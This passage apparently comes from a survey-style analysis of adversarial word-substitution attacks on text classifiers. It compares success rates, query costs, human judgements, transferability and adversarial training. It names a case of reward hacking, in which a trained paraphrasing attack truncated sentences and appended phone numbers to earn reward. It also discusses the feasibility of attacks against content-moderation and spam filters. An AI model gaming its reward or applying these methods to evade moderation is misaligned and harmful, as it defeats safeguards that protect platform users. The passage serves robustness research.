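Under the same constraints, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% of the film reviews, using an average of 52 queries, and on 50.9% of the financial texts, using 72. A beam search that could replace, add and delete words succeeded more often than the trained attack, on 93.9% of the reviews and 91.2% of the financial texts, but needed 976 and 1,331 queries respectively.

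Three of the paper's authors judged altered versions of 41 financial texts without knowing which attack had produced them. They found that 59% of the trained attack's texts kept their original sentiment, compared with 50% for the beam search. About four in ten of the trained attack's texts therefore satisfied all five automatic constraints but changed the correct answer. Before training, the paraphraser kept the sentiment in every case but rarely fooled the classifier.

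Some of the network's learned behaviour was what Roth and colleagues call reward hacking, which means earning the reward in ways its designers did not intend. The network cut sentences short, ignored grammar and appended telephone numbers. The researchers added the rules on length and contrast phrases after seeing such behaviour in training. Hard limits prevent an attack from trading meaning for success only to the extent that the automatic tests detect lost meaning.

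### Do human readers agree with the scores?

Fang and colleagues asked three crowd workers to judge 100 successful attacks from each of two datasets. Label agreement is the share of texts that the workers labelled correctly. The workers rated fluency from 1 to 5, and scored similarity of meaning as 1 for the same, 0.5 for unclear and 0 for different.

| Dataset | Text | Label agreement | Fluency | Similarity |
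|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Original | 0.95 | 4.5 | – |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.84 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 0.83 | 4.2 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | SDM-Attack | 0.90 | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| MNLI | Original | 0.88 | 4.0 | – |
| MNLI | TextFooler | 0.77 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| MNLI | BERT-Attack | 0.77 | 3.6 | 0.81 |
| MNLI | SDM-Attack | 0.79 | 3.7 | 0.83 |

SDM-Attack has the best ratings of the three attacks, but its lead in label agreement on MNLI is only 0.02. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about 0.08. The 0.06 lead on IMDB is more encouraging but also uncertain. Agreement was 0.05 lower on IMDB and 0.09 lower on MNLI than for the original texts, so some of the attacks counted as successes probably changed the text's correct label.

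Fang and colleagues also removed ratings that differed widely before averaging the rest. Raters are most likely to disagree about texts whose meaning has become unclear, so this step may have made the attacks look better than they were.

The raters did not assess the single-sentence reviews of MR, where losing one word can matter more than in a long review that repeats its verdict. In 2026, Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label attacked versions of 50 texts each from MR and IMDB. On texts altered by LBA, the group's own hard-label attack, the volunteers chose the correct sentiment 90.6% of the time for IMDB but only 70.4% for MR. For the four other attacks, the MR figure was between 62.8% and 67.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

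In the same tests, LBA changed an average of 12.4% of the words on MR and had a similarity of 0.87, so its edits look mild by the automatic measures. SDM-Attack changed almost the same share on MR, 12.3%, so this low rate doesn't guarantee that people would still give the original label.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a harsher result. Human raters found that only 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, even though the attack had done well on automatic measures. The attack replaced words with ones from a masked language model and could also delete words. All the rated texts were fact-checking claims, and nearly all came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist them, so other tasks might give better results.

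BODEGA's score matches human judgement more often, at least among the highest-scoring texts. Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring results of BERT-Attack on each of four tasks and judged that 82.5% of them preserved the original meaning. The meaning changed substantially in none of the propaganda sentences, five of the fact-checking claims and eight of the rumour threads. Since these were the highest-scoring texts, successful attacks in general probably preserve meaning less often.

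Some studies instead test whether readers notice the edits. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and found that synonym substitutions were hard to spot even for readers who knew the paper had been altered. An edit that reads smoothly can still change what a sentence claims. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks it evaluated fooled their classifiers, but often with unnatural language and without properly preserving the original label.

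### What happens under stricter limits?

If people reject many successful attacks, the obvious remedy is to tighten the limits until people accept most of them. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) did this with TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking whether two texts were "similar", since people may call texts similar just because most of the words match. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below 4 ("agree").

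They then used human judgements to choose new limits, without changing the search. A replacement word needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word in counter-fitted vectors, and the altered text needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the original text. A grammar checker rejected any text with new errors.

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
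|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The limit on individual words had the largest effect. Without it, success rates rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the sentence limit brought success rates to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. A limit of 0.9 on individual words would also remove many of the candidates that SDM-Attack relies on.

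Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time if the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. This may overstate the classifiers' robustness, because strict automatic limits also reject good substitutions, such as those in SDM-Attack's version of the Davis review. The share of texts vulnerable to a valid attack probably lies between the figures in the two columns.

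### Can figures from different papers be compared?

On SNLI, Fang and colleagues report that BERT-Attack succeeds 81.9% of the time, while Chen and colleagues report that it reduces the classifier's accuracy to 5.7%. Fang and colleagues' classifier had an accuracy of 89.1% before any attack, so their result corresponds to a post-attack accuracy of 89.1% × (1 − 0.819) = 16.1%, nearly three times Chen and colleagues' figure.

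The classifiers and limits may differ. Fang and colleagues' 40% rule allows an attack to change at most three words of an eight-word sentence. Chen and colleagues' table gives 5.73% for both BERT-Attack and the untrained version of RL-ATTACK, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

TextFooler's results on the MR film reviews vary even more. The victim model is BERT in every row except the third, which uses DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT.

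| Paper | Main conditions | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | At most 50 queries | 13.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | At most 150 queries | 73.2% |
| Roth and colleagues | Five constraints on the text | 67.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | Fewer than 40% of words changed | 80.5% |
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler's original limits | 86.6% or 91.1%, in different tables |
| Morris and colleagues | Limits based on human judgements | 10.6% |

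A new attack with an 85% success rate could therefore look like a large improvement or none, depending on which row a reader compares it with.

Morris and colleagues found that this had already misled researchers. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an earlier genetic algorithm, which suggested that TextFooler had the better search. When they ran both searches on MR with the same limits, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, though it used at least 40 times as many queries. Under TextFooler's limits, it succeeded on 95.0% of texts, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search. Under the stricter limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. Tightening the limits lowered success by more than 80 percentage points with either search, while the choice of search changed it by less than four.

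## How much of the gain comes from the order of attack?

In the main experiment, SDM-Attack had a higher success rate than TextFooler on all six datasets. The gap ranged from 1.2 percentage points on SNLI to 11.7 on AG's News. These gaps do not measure the effect of order alone, because the attacks also differ in how they replace words, which could change the success rate even if the order were the same. Both take candidates from the same counter-fitted word vectors, but SDM-Attack picks the candidate with the highest reward, which may include fluency and similarity, while TextFooler picks the one that lowers the true label's probability most. TextFooler also leaves a word unchanged if no candidate lowers that probability, whereas SDM-Attack replaces every word it selects.

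### SDM-Attack with BERT-Attack's substitutes

Fang and colleagues ran a closer test with a variant called SDM-Attack-mlm. It keeps the trained word finder but gets its substitutes from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does.

| Dataset | Success, BERT-Attack | Success, variant | Words changed, BERT-Attack | Words changed, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 89.8% | 90.0% | 12.4% | 10.6% |
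| IMDB | 88.2% | 88.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| AG's News | 74.6% | 76.2% | 15.6% | 15.0% |
| MR | 83.2% | 84.3% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

The success rate rises by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the perturbation rate falls by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Semantic similarity changes by at most 0.01.

The paper gives no error bars for these figures. If two attacks get different results on 10% of 1,000 texts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their success rates is about 2 points, which is larger than any of the four gains. The lower perturbation rates are somewhat better evidence. An attack can lower its average perturbation rate by failing on difficult texts, but the variant succeeded slightly more often than BERT-Attack.

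Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is "not particularly obvious". They attribute this to a masked language model proposing different candidates as the text changes, so the word finder has to learn from a larger and shifting set of possible results and is harder to train. They report that adding more training texts did not help much.

On these four datasets, SDM-Attack leads TextFooler by an average of 6.2 points, while the variant leads BERT-Attack by an average of 0.8. If the explanation is right, a learned order helps more when the candidates are fixed synonyms. But the 6.2-point lead could also come from other differences between SDM-Attack and TextFooler. Even comparing the variant with BERT-Attack does not isolate order completely, because BERT-Attack lists its candidates once, from the original text.

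### Changing only the search

In 2020, Yoo and colleagues compared search methods, giving each the same candidate words and constraints. The candidates came from counter-fitted word vectors, WordNet or HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their sememes, or basic units of meaning. Each method could change a word only once but could make as many queries as it needed. The test texts included 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 MR reviews.

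The first three methods in the table differ only in the order of words, since all of them insert the best candidate for each word in the current text. Unlike deletion ranking, the PWWS ranking takes each word's best substitute into account. Greedy search re-scores every candidate before each change, and the beam search here keeps the eight best texts. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Method | Yelp, vectors | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, vectors | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet |
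|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% | 91.9% | 54.3% | 17.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 95.1% | 58.2% | 21.0% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 93.2% | 63.2% | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Beam search | 42.7% | 95.6% | 67.3% | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% |

Deletion ranking beat random order by less than 5 points in four of the six columns and by 19.6 points on Yelp with HowNet candidates. On MR with word vectors, it did slightly worse than random order. Greedy search beat deletion ranking by 1.3 to 25 points.

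The order of attack had a clearer effect on the number of changes. The next table gives the average share of words changed, counting only texts that every method attacked successfully.

| Method | Yelp, vectors | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, vectors | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.2% | 7.5% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 17.3% |
| Deletion ranking | 6.9% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 14.6% |
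| PWWS ranking | 4.4% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Greedy search | 3.4% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 10.3% |
| Beam search | 3.2% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 10.1% |

Greedy search changed about half as many words as deletion ranking on Yelp and 20% to 30% fewer on MR. Most of this reduction doesn't require updating the order during the attack, since the static PWWS ranking achieved 71% to 77% of it on Yelp and 88% to 95% on MR. The main weakness of deletion ranking is therefore that it ignores how good a word's substitutes are. Re-scoring after each change helps further, especially in long reviews.

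Looking ahead with beam search added less. Compared with greedy search, it raised the success rate by 1.2 to 6.4 points but reduced the share of words changed by at most 0.3 points. It also took many more queries. On Yelp with WordNet candidates, beam search used 9,674 queries per successful attack, compared with 1,480 for greedy search.

These results suggest another explanation for SDM-Attack's gains. Its word finder may have learned which words tend to have effective substitutes. That alone could produce a better order than deletion ranking, even if the word finder ignored the changes already made to the text.

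### Why other tests find larger effects

Jin and colleagues found a much larger effect when they chose words at random instead of by TextFooler's ranking. Accuracy after the attack rose by more than 45% on MR, AG's News and SNLI. But they kept the share of changed words the same, so the random attack could not make up for poor choices by changing more words. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, the random attack could continue through the whole text. A good order therefore matters most when the limit on changes is tight. SDM-Attack was tested with a loose limit of 40%, so a better order should reduce the number of changes more than it raises the success rate.

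Other tests of random order give intermediate results:

- In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), random order lowered the success rate by 7% on average and raised the perturbation rate by 6%.
- In *LimeAttack* (2023), a hard-label attack with a limit of 1,000 queries, it lowered the success rate by 9% on MR and 6% on SST-2, another dataset of short film reviews.
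- In *Breaking BERT* (2021), an attack on models that find names in text, it lowered the success rate from 37.3% to 9.5%.

The attack on name-finding models also shows why perturbation rates can mislead. With random order, the average share of changed words fell from 13.8% to 6.9%, because the few remaining successes needed few changes. The success rate also had a spread of 4.3 points with random order, compared with 0.5 with ranked order, so a single run of a random baseline can make a ranking look much better or worse than it is.

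A better estimate of each word's importance doesn't always produce a better attack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* compares two ways of ranking words within the same beam search. One measures the effect of masking each word, and the other uses LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. LIME's BODEGA score was higher in three of seven comparisons and lower in four, and it used 1.7 to 7.5 times as many queries. On rumour threads with BERT as the victim, LIME reduced the success rate from 90% to 70%. The trials were small, and beam search can partly compensate for a poor ranking.

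### Can the constraints hide the effect of order?

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argued that the benchmark used by Yoo and colleagues was poorly suited to comparing search methods. They added a simple attack that goes through the words in random order, tries one random candidate for each, and keeps the candidate if it lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. They ran the methods with the original strict constraints and then without any. The table shows their results for BERT on MR.

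| Method | Success, strict | Queries, strict | Success, unconstrained | Queries, unconstrained | Words changed, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, random candidate | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Random order, best candidate | 16.8% | 13 | 99.6% | 173 | 20.2% |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| PWWS ranking | 18.6% | 44 | 99.6% | 894 | 10.0% |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
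| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |

Under the strict constraints, the simplest attack achieved more than half the success rate of beam search with about 3% of the queries. Berger and colleagues found that few words had any permitted substitute. At a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, words in the counter-fitted vectors have 0.72 neighbours on average, and the other constraints remove some of those. If only three words in a review have substitutes, an attack can try all of them in any order.

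Without constraints, nearly every method that picked the best candidate succeeded on nearly every text, so success rates could not separate the methods, but the number of changed words could. Random order changed more than twice as many words as greedy search, while the PWWS ranking came close to greedy search. A better order could also do little to raise the success rate of RL-ATTACK, which may insert almost any token, since Chen and colleagues achieved near-total success with a static deletion ranking.

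The two sets of results also show how much a repeated measurement can vary. Yoo and colleagues reported a success rate of 21.0% for the PWWS ranking under the strict constraints, compared with 18.6% in the later paper. The later paper used a slightly different score to guide the search, although Berger and colleagues report that this choice made no difference in their experiments. The 2.4-point gap is larger than any of the gains from the masked-model variant of SDM-Attack.

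### PivotAttack and the direction of search

PivotAttack, from March 2026, changes the direction of the search in the hard-label setting. Many hard-label attacks start with a heavily altered text that already fools the classifier, then undo changes to bring it closer to the original. PivotAttack starts with the original text and looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label stable. Liang and colleagues score a set $S$ by its retention precision:

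$$p_S = \Pr\big(F(z) = F(x)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a random alteration of the text $x$ that leaves the words in $S$ unchanged. If 12 of 15 such texts keep the label, the estimate is 0.8.

Estimating this precisely for every set would take too many queries. PivotAttack treats choosing a set as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with a limited number of plays. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query is one play. The attack keeps upper and lower bounds on each estimate and queries the sets it cannot yet rank with confidence. Once it has a pivot set, it replaces those words with synonyms.

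With a limit of 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR reviews against BERT, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven other hard-label attacks. On Yelp it tied with the best of them at 9.7%. The attacks differ in more than how they choose words, so the tests that removed one part at a time, which used a recurrent network as the victim, are more informative.

| Version | Yelp | MR |
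|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Random order for the remaining words | 16.6% | 50.2% |
| Fixed limit on changed words | 14.4% | 47.2% |

Choosing the pivot set carefully added 3.1 points on Yelp and 4.6 on MR, while the order of the remaining words made almost no difference. The full PivotAttack also loosens its limit on how many words it can change when many queries remain. With a fixed limit, its success rate on MR falls below the 48.3% that Liang and colleagues report for LimeAttack, the strongest competing attack on that dataset. PivotAttack's lead on MR therefore depends on its flexible limit as well as on finding better words.

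### OASIS: ordering whole attacks

OASIS, from August 2026, optimises the order in which complete attacks run, rather than the order in which words are substituted. It runs three hard-label attacks in sequence on each text and stops when one succeeds within the constraints. Each attack starts from the original text, but all three share a limit of 1,000 queries.

There are seven attacks to choose from, so the number of possible chains is $7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$. Chen and colleagues, the group behind OASIS, search them as follows:

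1. Draw 30 chains at random and test each on 100 MR reviews, with BERT as the victim. Record its success rate and perturbation rate.
2. Create new chains by combining the beginning of one chain with attacks from another. Sometimes swap two attacks or replace one.
3. Test the new chains and keep the best 30, using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several aims. It favours chains that no other chain beats on both measures.
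4. Repeat for up to ten generations.
5. From the final Pareto front, choose one chain with a rule called TOPSIS.

TOPSIS compares each chain with an ideal point, which combines the best success rate and the best perturbation rate on the front, and with the corresponding worst point. If $d^+$ is the distance to the ideal and $d^-$ the distance to the worst, it picks the chain with the highest value of

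$$\frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

If each generation produces 30 new chains, the genetic algorithm can run up to 330 tests. An exhaustive search, which the paper calls impractical, would need 210 to test every chain once.

The order of attacks affects success differently from the order of words. Replacing one word changes the effect of replacing the next, but each attack in a chain starts from the original text, so with enough queries for all three attacks, the chain would succeed on the same texts in any order, apart from random variation. Under the shared query limit, a slow attack at the start can use up the queries a better one needs. The order also determines which successful text the chain returns, and so how many words it changes.

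The chosen chain was HQAAttack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. The table compares it with other chains in attacks on Qwen2.5, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Yahoo is a dataset of longer texts, covering ten topics.

| Attacks, in order | How chosen | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQAAttack alone | – | 37.5% | 55.8% |
| HQAAttack, VIWHard, TextHacker | Full method | 42.0% | 56.5% |
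| HQAAttack, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack | Three best single attacks | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| VIWHard, HQAAttack, TextHoaxer | Search for success rate only | 40.8% | 27.3% |
| VIWHard, TextHoaxer, SSPAttack | Random search | 41.2% | 28.1% |
| SSPAttack, LimeAttack, VIWHard | Random chain | 34.5% | 42.6% |

No two of these chains contain the same three attacks in a different order, so we cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of the choice of attacks using the table. The low Yahoo results for the two chains that start with VIWHard suggest that order may matter. One of them includes HQAAttack but succeeds less than half as often as HQAAttack alone, as would happen if VIWHard used most of the queries first.

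Another result, on Yahoo, makes this reading less certain. The chain of the three best single attacks also starts with HQAAttack, so it should succeed at least as often as HQAAttack alone, but its success rate is 6.3 points lower. Random variation or a difference in settings must explain that gap, and could explain part of the other gaps. The full method beats HQAAttack alone by only 0.7 points on Yahoo, but by 4.5 points on SST-2.

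### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would change only the word finder. Each version of the attack would use the same victim model and the same list of candidates, drawn up from the original text. It would insert the candidate that most lowers the true label's probability, without penalties for fluency or similarity. Similarity checks would compare each new text with the original, not the previously edited one.

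| Word finder | When it chooses the order | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Once, at the start | None |
| Deletion ranking | Once, at the start | None |
| Ranking by best substitute | Once, at the start | None |
| Ranking by best substitute, repeated | Before every change | None |
| Network with a fixed order | Once, at the start | Return of the whole path |
| Short-sighted network | Before every change | Immediate reward only |
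| Full network | Before every change | Return of the whole path |

The most important comparison is between the full network and the network with a fixed order. Both learn from whole attack paths, but only the full network can react to earlier substitutions. Comparing the full network with the short-sighted one would show whether planning ahead helps. Przybyła and colleagues made a similar comparison in a small trial of XARELLO and found little difference. Fang and colleagues found that SDM-Attack did much worse with an untrained word finder, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of a better static ranking.

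The constraints should be neither so strict that few words have candidate substitutes nor so loose that every method succeeds. Success rates at several limits on the share of words changed, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, would show where order begins to matter. Comparisons of the number of changes should include only texts that every version attacks successfully.

Testing each version of the attack without a query limit would measure the quality of its order. A second test should give every version the same query limit and count toward it any queries used to rank the words before the first substitution. The queries used for training should be reported separately.

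The experiment would also have to be much larger than existing ones. If two versions get different results on 10% of texts, measuring the difference in success rate to within half a percentage point takes about 15,000 texts. The Yelp and IMDB test sets are large enough, but MR has only about 1,000 test reviews. Each network would also need several training runs with different random seeds. If the success rate varies by about one point between runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.45 points.

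If the fixed-order network did as well as the full one, SDM-Attack's advantage would come from learning a better static ranking, and its word finder would need to run only once per text.

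## Does a learned attack carry over, and can classifiers be trained against it?

Training an attack takes far more queries than attacking a single text, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker can reuse the result. The attacker might apply the trained policy to new texts from the same dataset, with the same victim model. The policy might also work on another dataset or against another victim. The attacker can also take altered texts that have already fooled one model and try them on a different one.

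Transferring the learned attack and transferring its finished texts are separate tests. When SDM-Attack is run on a new victim model, it still queries that model about up to 50 candidates at every step, so only its choice of words has to carry over. A finished text has to fool the new model without that feedback.

### New texts from the same dataset

Sabir and colleagues trained ReinforceBug on 70% of each task's test texts and then used it against the same classifiers on the other 30%. The held-out texts, which they call unseen datasets, come from the same collections as the training texts. The table shows success rates on both sets and the time each attack took on the held-out texts.

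| Task | ReinforceBug, training texts | ReinforceBug, new texts | TextFooler, same training texts | TextFooler, same new texts | Time, ReinforceBug | Time, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 33.2% | 31.8% | 22.3% | 21.0% | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| Twitter spam | 15.0% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 47 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Yelp reviews | 39.4% | 46.2% | 33.8% | 39.3% | 39 hours | 64 hours |
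| Toxic comments | 31.2% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 16.1% | 9 hours | 15 hours |

ReinforceBug's success rate never fell by more than 2.3 points on new texts, and on Yelp it rose by 6.8 points. TextFooler does no training, but its success rate also rose on Yelp, by 5.5 points, so the new reviews were probably easier to attack. On Twitter, ReinforceBug's success rate fell enough to remove almost all of its lead over TextFooler.

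Excluding training time, ReinforceBug took 37% to 50% less time than TextFooler because it already had its list of important words and had learned which edits to make.

### New datasets and new victims

Fang and colleagues trained SDM-Attack's word finder on each of four datasets and tested it on all four. Each dataset has its own fine-tuned BERT classifier, so a change of dataset is also a change of victim. For comparison, they ran a word finder with a randomly initialised BERT and no training. These are the success rates:

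| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on Yelp | Trained on IMDB | Trained on MR | Trained on AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.9% | 87.6% | 82.9% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
| IMDB | 56.1% | 85.8% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 59.2% |
| MR | 27.8% | 40.5% | 51.4% | 66.5% | 29.9% |
| AG's News | 38.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 39.6% | 53.2% |

The word finder trained on Yelp succeeded on 85.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with 56.1% for the untrained one and 89.3% for one trained on IMDB itself, so it kept 89% of the gain from training. The word finder trained on MR kept 97% of the gain on IMDB, but the one trained on IMDB kept only 61% on MR. The limit on changes may explain this difference. An attack must change fewer than 40% of the words, which allows 85 changes in an average IMDB review but only seven in an average MR review, so choosing the wrong word to change hurts an attack more on MR.

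Much less carried over between film reviews and news. Training on AG's News added only 2.1 to 3.5 points on the three review datasets, and training on MR added 1.3 points on AG's News. Differences this small could be due to chance in a test on 1,000 texts. Every trained word finder beat the untrained one, as Fang and colleagues point out, but the pattern suggests that the word finders mainly learned which words express sentiment. A general skill at ordering substitutions should have helped on news as well.

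The untrained word finder still fooled the classifier on more than half of the Yelp and IMDB reviews. The substitution rule, which tests every candidate replacement on the classifier, achieves this even when the words to replace are chosen arbitrarily. The description of the untrained BERT suggests that all its weights were random. If so, it also lacked BERT's ordinary pre-training, and some of the gap between the trained and untrained word finders may come from the knowledge of English BERT gained in pre-training rather than from reinforcement learning.

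Even the results for training and testing on the same dataset are lower than in the main experiment:

| Dataset | Main experiment | Transfer experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.8% | 87.6% |
| IMDB | 91.4% | 89.3% |
| MR | 85.6% | 66.5% |
| AG's News | 77.9% | 53.2% |

Fang and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could come from shorter training or stricter limits. The gap matters because TextFooler, which needs no training, succeeded on 80.5% of MR reviews and 66.2% of AG's News texts in the main experiment. Those rates are higher than the transfer experiment's rates for word finders trained on the same dataset they were tested on. Without a test of TextFooler under the transfer experiment's conditions, it is unclear whether a transferred policy is better than a static ranking.

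SDM-Attack's success rates on MR against victims other than BERT were 84.4% for RoBERTa, 80.7% for a recurrent network and 72.1% for a convolutional one. Fang and colleagues do not state whether they trained a new word finder for each victim, so these results do not show whether a single trained policy works against several kinds of model.

### Finished texts shown to another model

Sabir and colleagues also tested the texts that had fooled one classifier on three others trained for the same task. The table shows the average share of these texts that fooled the other classifiers.

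| Task | TextBugger | TextFooler | ReinforceBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 28.3% | 23.9% | 30.4% |
| Twitter spam | 30.8% | 38.4% | 49.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 22.6% | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Toxic comments | 45.7% | 59.7% | 69.1% |

ReinforceBug's texts had the highest rate in 10 of the 12 individual comparisons and averaged 46% overall. This is possibly because its agent searches for edits that work on many texts at once, which may favour weaknesses that several classifiers share.

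However, an attack with a high transfer rate can still fool a second model on few texts if it rarely fools the first. On Twitter, ReinforceBug fooled its original victim on 15.0% of tweets. If 49.4% of those also fooled a second model, the attack fooled both on only about 7% of all tweets. The same calculation for TextBugger gives about 20% (66.0% × 30.8%), although its heavy misspellings make many of those tweets unusable.

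Mistakes that a classifier makes without any attack can also inflate transfer rates. One of the three new classifiers for toxic comments had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of only 69%, so it would have misclassified many of the original comments. Sabir and colleagues do not report removing those comments from the count.

Some attacks are designed to transfer. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes using several surrogate models, which the attacker controls, to build a set of $K$ altered versions of each text. The attack succeeds if at least one version fools the victim model. If each version had an independent 30% chance, five versions would succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Versions of the same text are rarely independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but success rates measured with different values of $K$ are still not comparable.

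### When does training pay?

Suppose that training takes $Q$ queries, an attack without training takes $q_0$ queries per text, and the trained attack takes $q_1$. Training saves queries overall once the number of attacked texts $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{Q}{q_0 - q_1}$$

On fact-checking with a BERT classifier, the trained XARELLO used 140 fewer queries per text than BERT-Attack, but training it took between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. An attacker would therefore have to attack between about 2,300 and 11,400 texts to save as many queries as training used. XARELLO also succeeded more often, which might make training worthwhile with fewer texts, but an attacker with only a few hundred texts would use fewer queries with BERT-Attack.

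Several papers on learned attacks don't report the number of training queries, which this calculation needs. Fang and colleagues instead give SDM-Attack's training time in hours, and Sabir and colleagues report 30 training episodes for ReinforceBug. ReinforceBug can use many queries even before its first episode, because it deletes each frequent word from every text that contains it. If each of the roughly 6,900 Enron training e-mails contained 100 such words, this step would take about 690,000 queries.

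Fang and colleagues say that training adds negligible overhead when an attacker has a large batch of texts. This must be true for a large enough batch, but their test batch was too small for it to hold. They trained on 2,500 texts per dataset and tested on 1,000, so even one pass through the training texts involved more attacks than the test did.

The soft-label attack by Zang and colleagues starts learning afresh on each text, so its query counts include all the queries it learns from. The counts for their hard-label attack leave out the queries used to train it on a substitute victim. Those queries go to the attacker's own model, so they take computing time but incur no fees and can't alert the real victim's owner.

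### Victims that change

Training a policy is worthwhile only if it saves more queries than the training used before the victim changes too much for the policy to work. Przybyła and colleagues raise this problem for attacks on content moderation and also doubt that a platform would tolerate the number of queries training needs. Social media companies don't publish their limits, but firms that schedule posts for clients cite limits of 10 to 100 submissions a day. Przybyła and colleagues therefore allowed their attack only 50 queries per text.

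At 100 submissions a day, XARELLO's minimum of 320,000 training queries would take one account almost nine years. A hundred accounts could finish in 32 days, but a platform that retrained monthly would have replaced the classifier by then.

The learned policy might still work after a minor update to the classifier. SDM-Attack's word finders kept most of their gain when transferred between Yelp and IMDB, where both the texts and the victim classifier changed, and a classifier retrained for the same task may differ less than that. But Fang and colleagues did not test a word finder on successive versions of one classifier, and an update designed to stop the attack could weaken it more than routine retraining would.

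### Training a classifier on attacked texts

Fang and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They fine-tuned BERT on its original training data plus texts generated by SDM-Attack, then attacked it again. The table shows the results before and after this training, with post-attack accuracy calculated from the accuracy before the attack and the attack's success rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Attack success rate | Words changed | Post-attack accuracy |
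|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 97.4% → 97.0% | 95.8% → 82.5% | 8.2% → 13.5% | 4.1% → 17.0% |
| IMDB | 91.6% → 90.5% | 91.4% → 79.2% | 4.1% → 8.5% | 7.9% → 18.8% |
| AG's News | 94.6% → 91.8% | 77.9% → 50.6% | 15.3% → 23.3% | 20.9% → 45.3% |
| MR | 96.9% → 92.4% | 85.6% → 72.0% | 12.3% → 16.7% | 14.0% → 25.9% |
| SNLI | 89.1% → 88.2% | 85.5% → 78.6% | 15.9% → 17.1% | 12.9% → 18.9% |
| MNLI | 84.5% → 76.8% | 78.7% → 58.6% | 13.8% → 15.2% | 18.0% → 31.8% |

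Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack on every dataset. The effect was largest on AG's News, where the attack's success rate fell from 77.9% to 50.6% and successful attacks had to change more words. But on every dataset, the attack still fooled the retrained classifier on at least half of the texts it had classified correctly.

Fang and colleagues write that accuracy on ordinary texts is "barely affected", which is fair for Yelp, SNLI and IMDB, where it fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. These are the only three datasets in the main part of the paper; the others are in an appendix. On MNLI, accuracy fell by 7.7 points, which raised the error rate by half, from 15.5% to 23.2%. On MR, the error rate more than doubled, from 3.1% to 7.6%.

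Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On MNLI, retraining gains 13.8 points on attacked texts and loses 7.7 on ordinary ones. If $a$ is the share of inputs that are attacks and all errors are equally costly, retraining reduces the total number of errors only if

$$13.8\,a > 7.7\,(1 - a)$$

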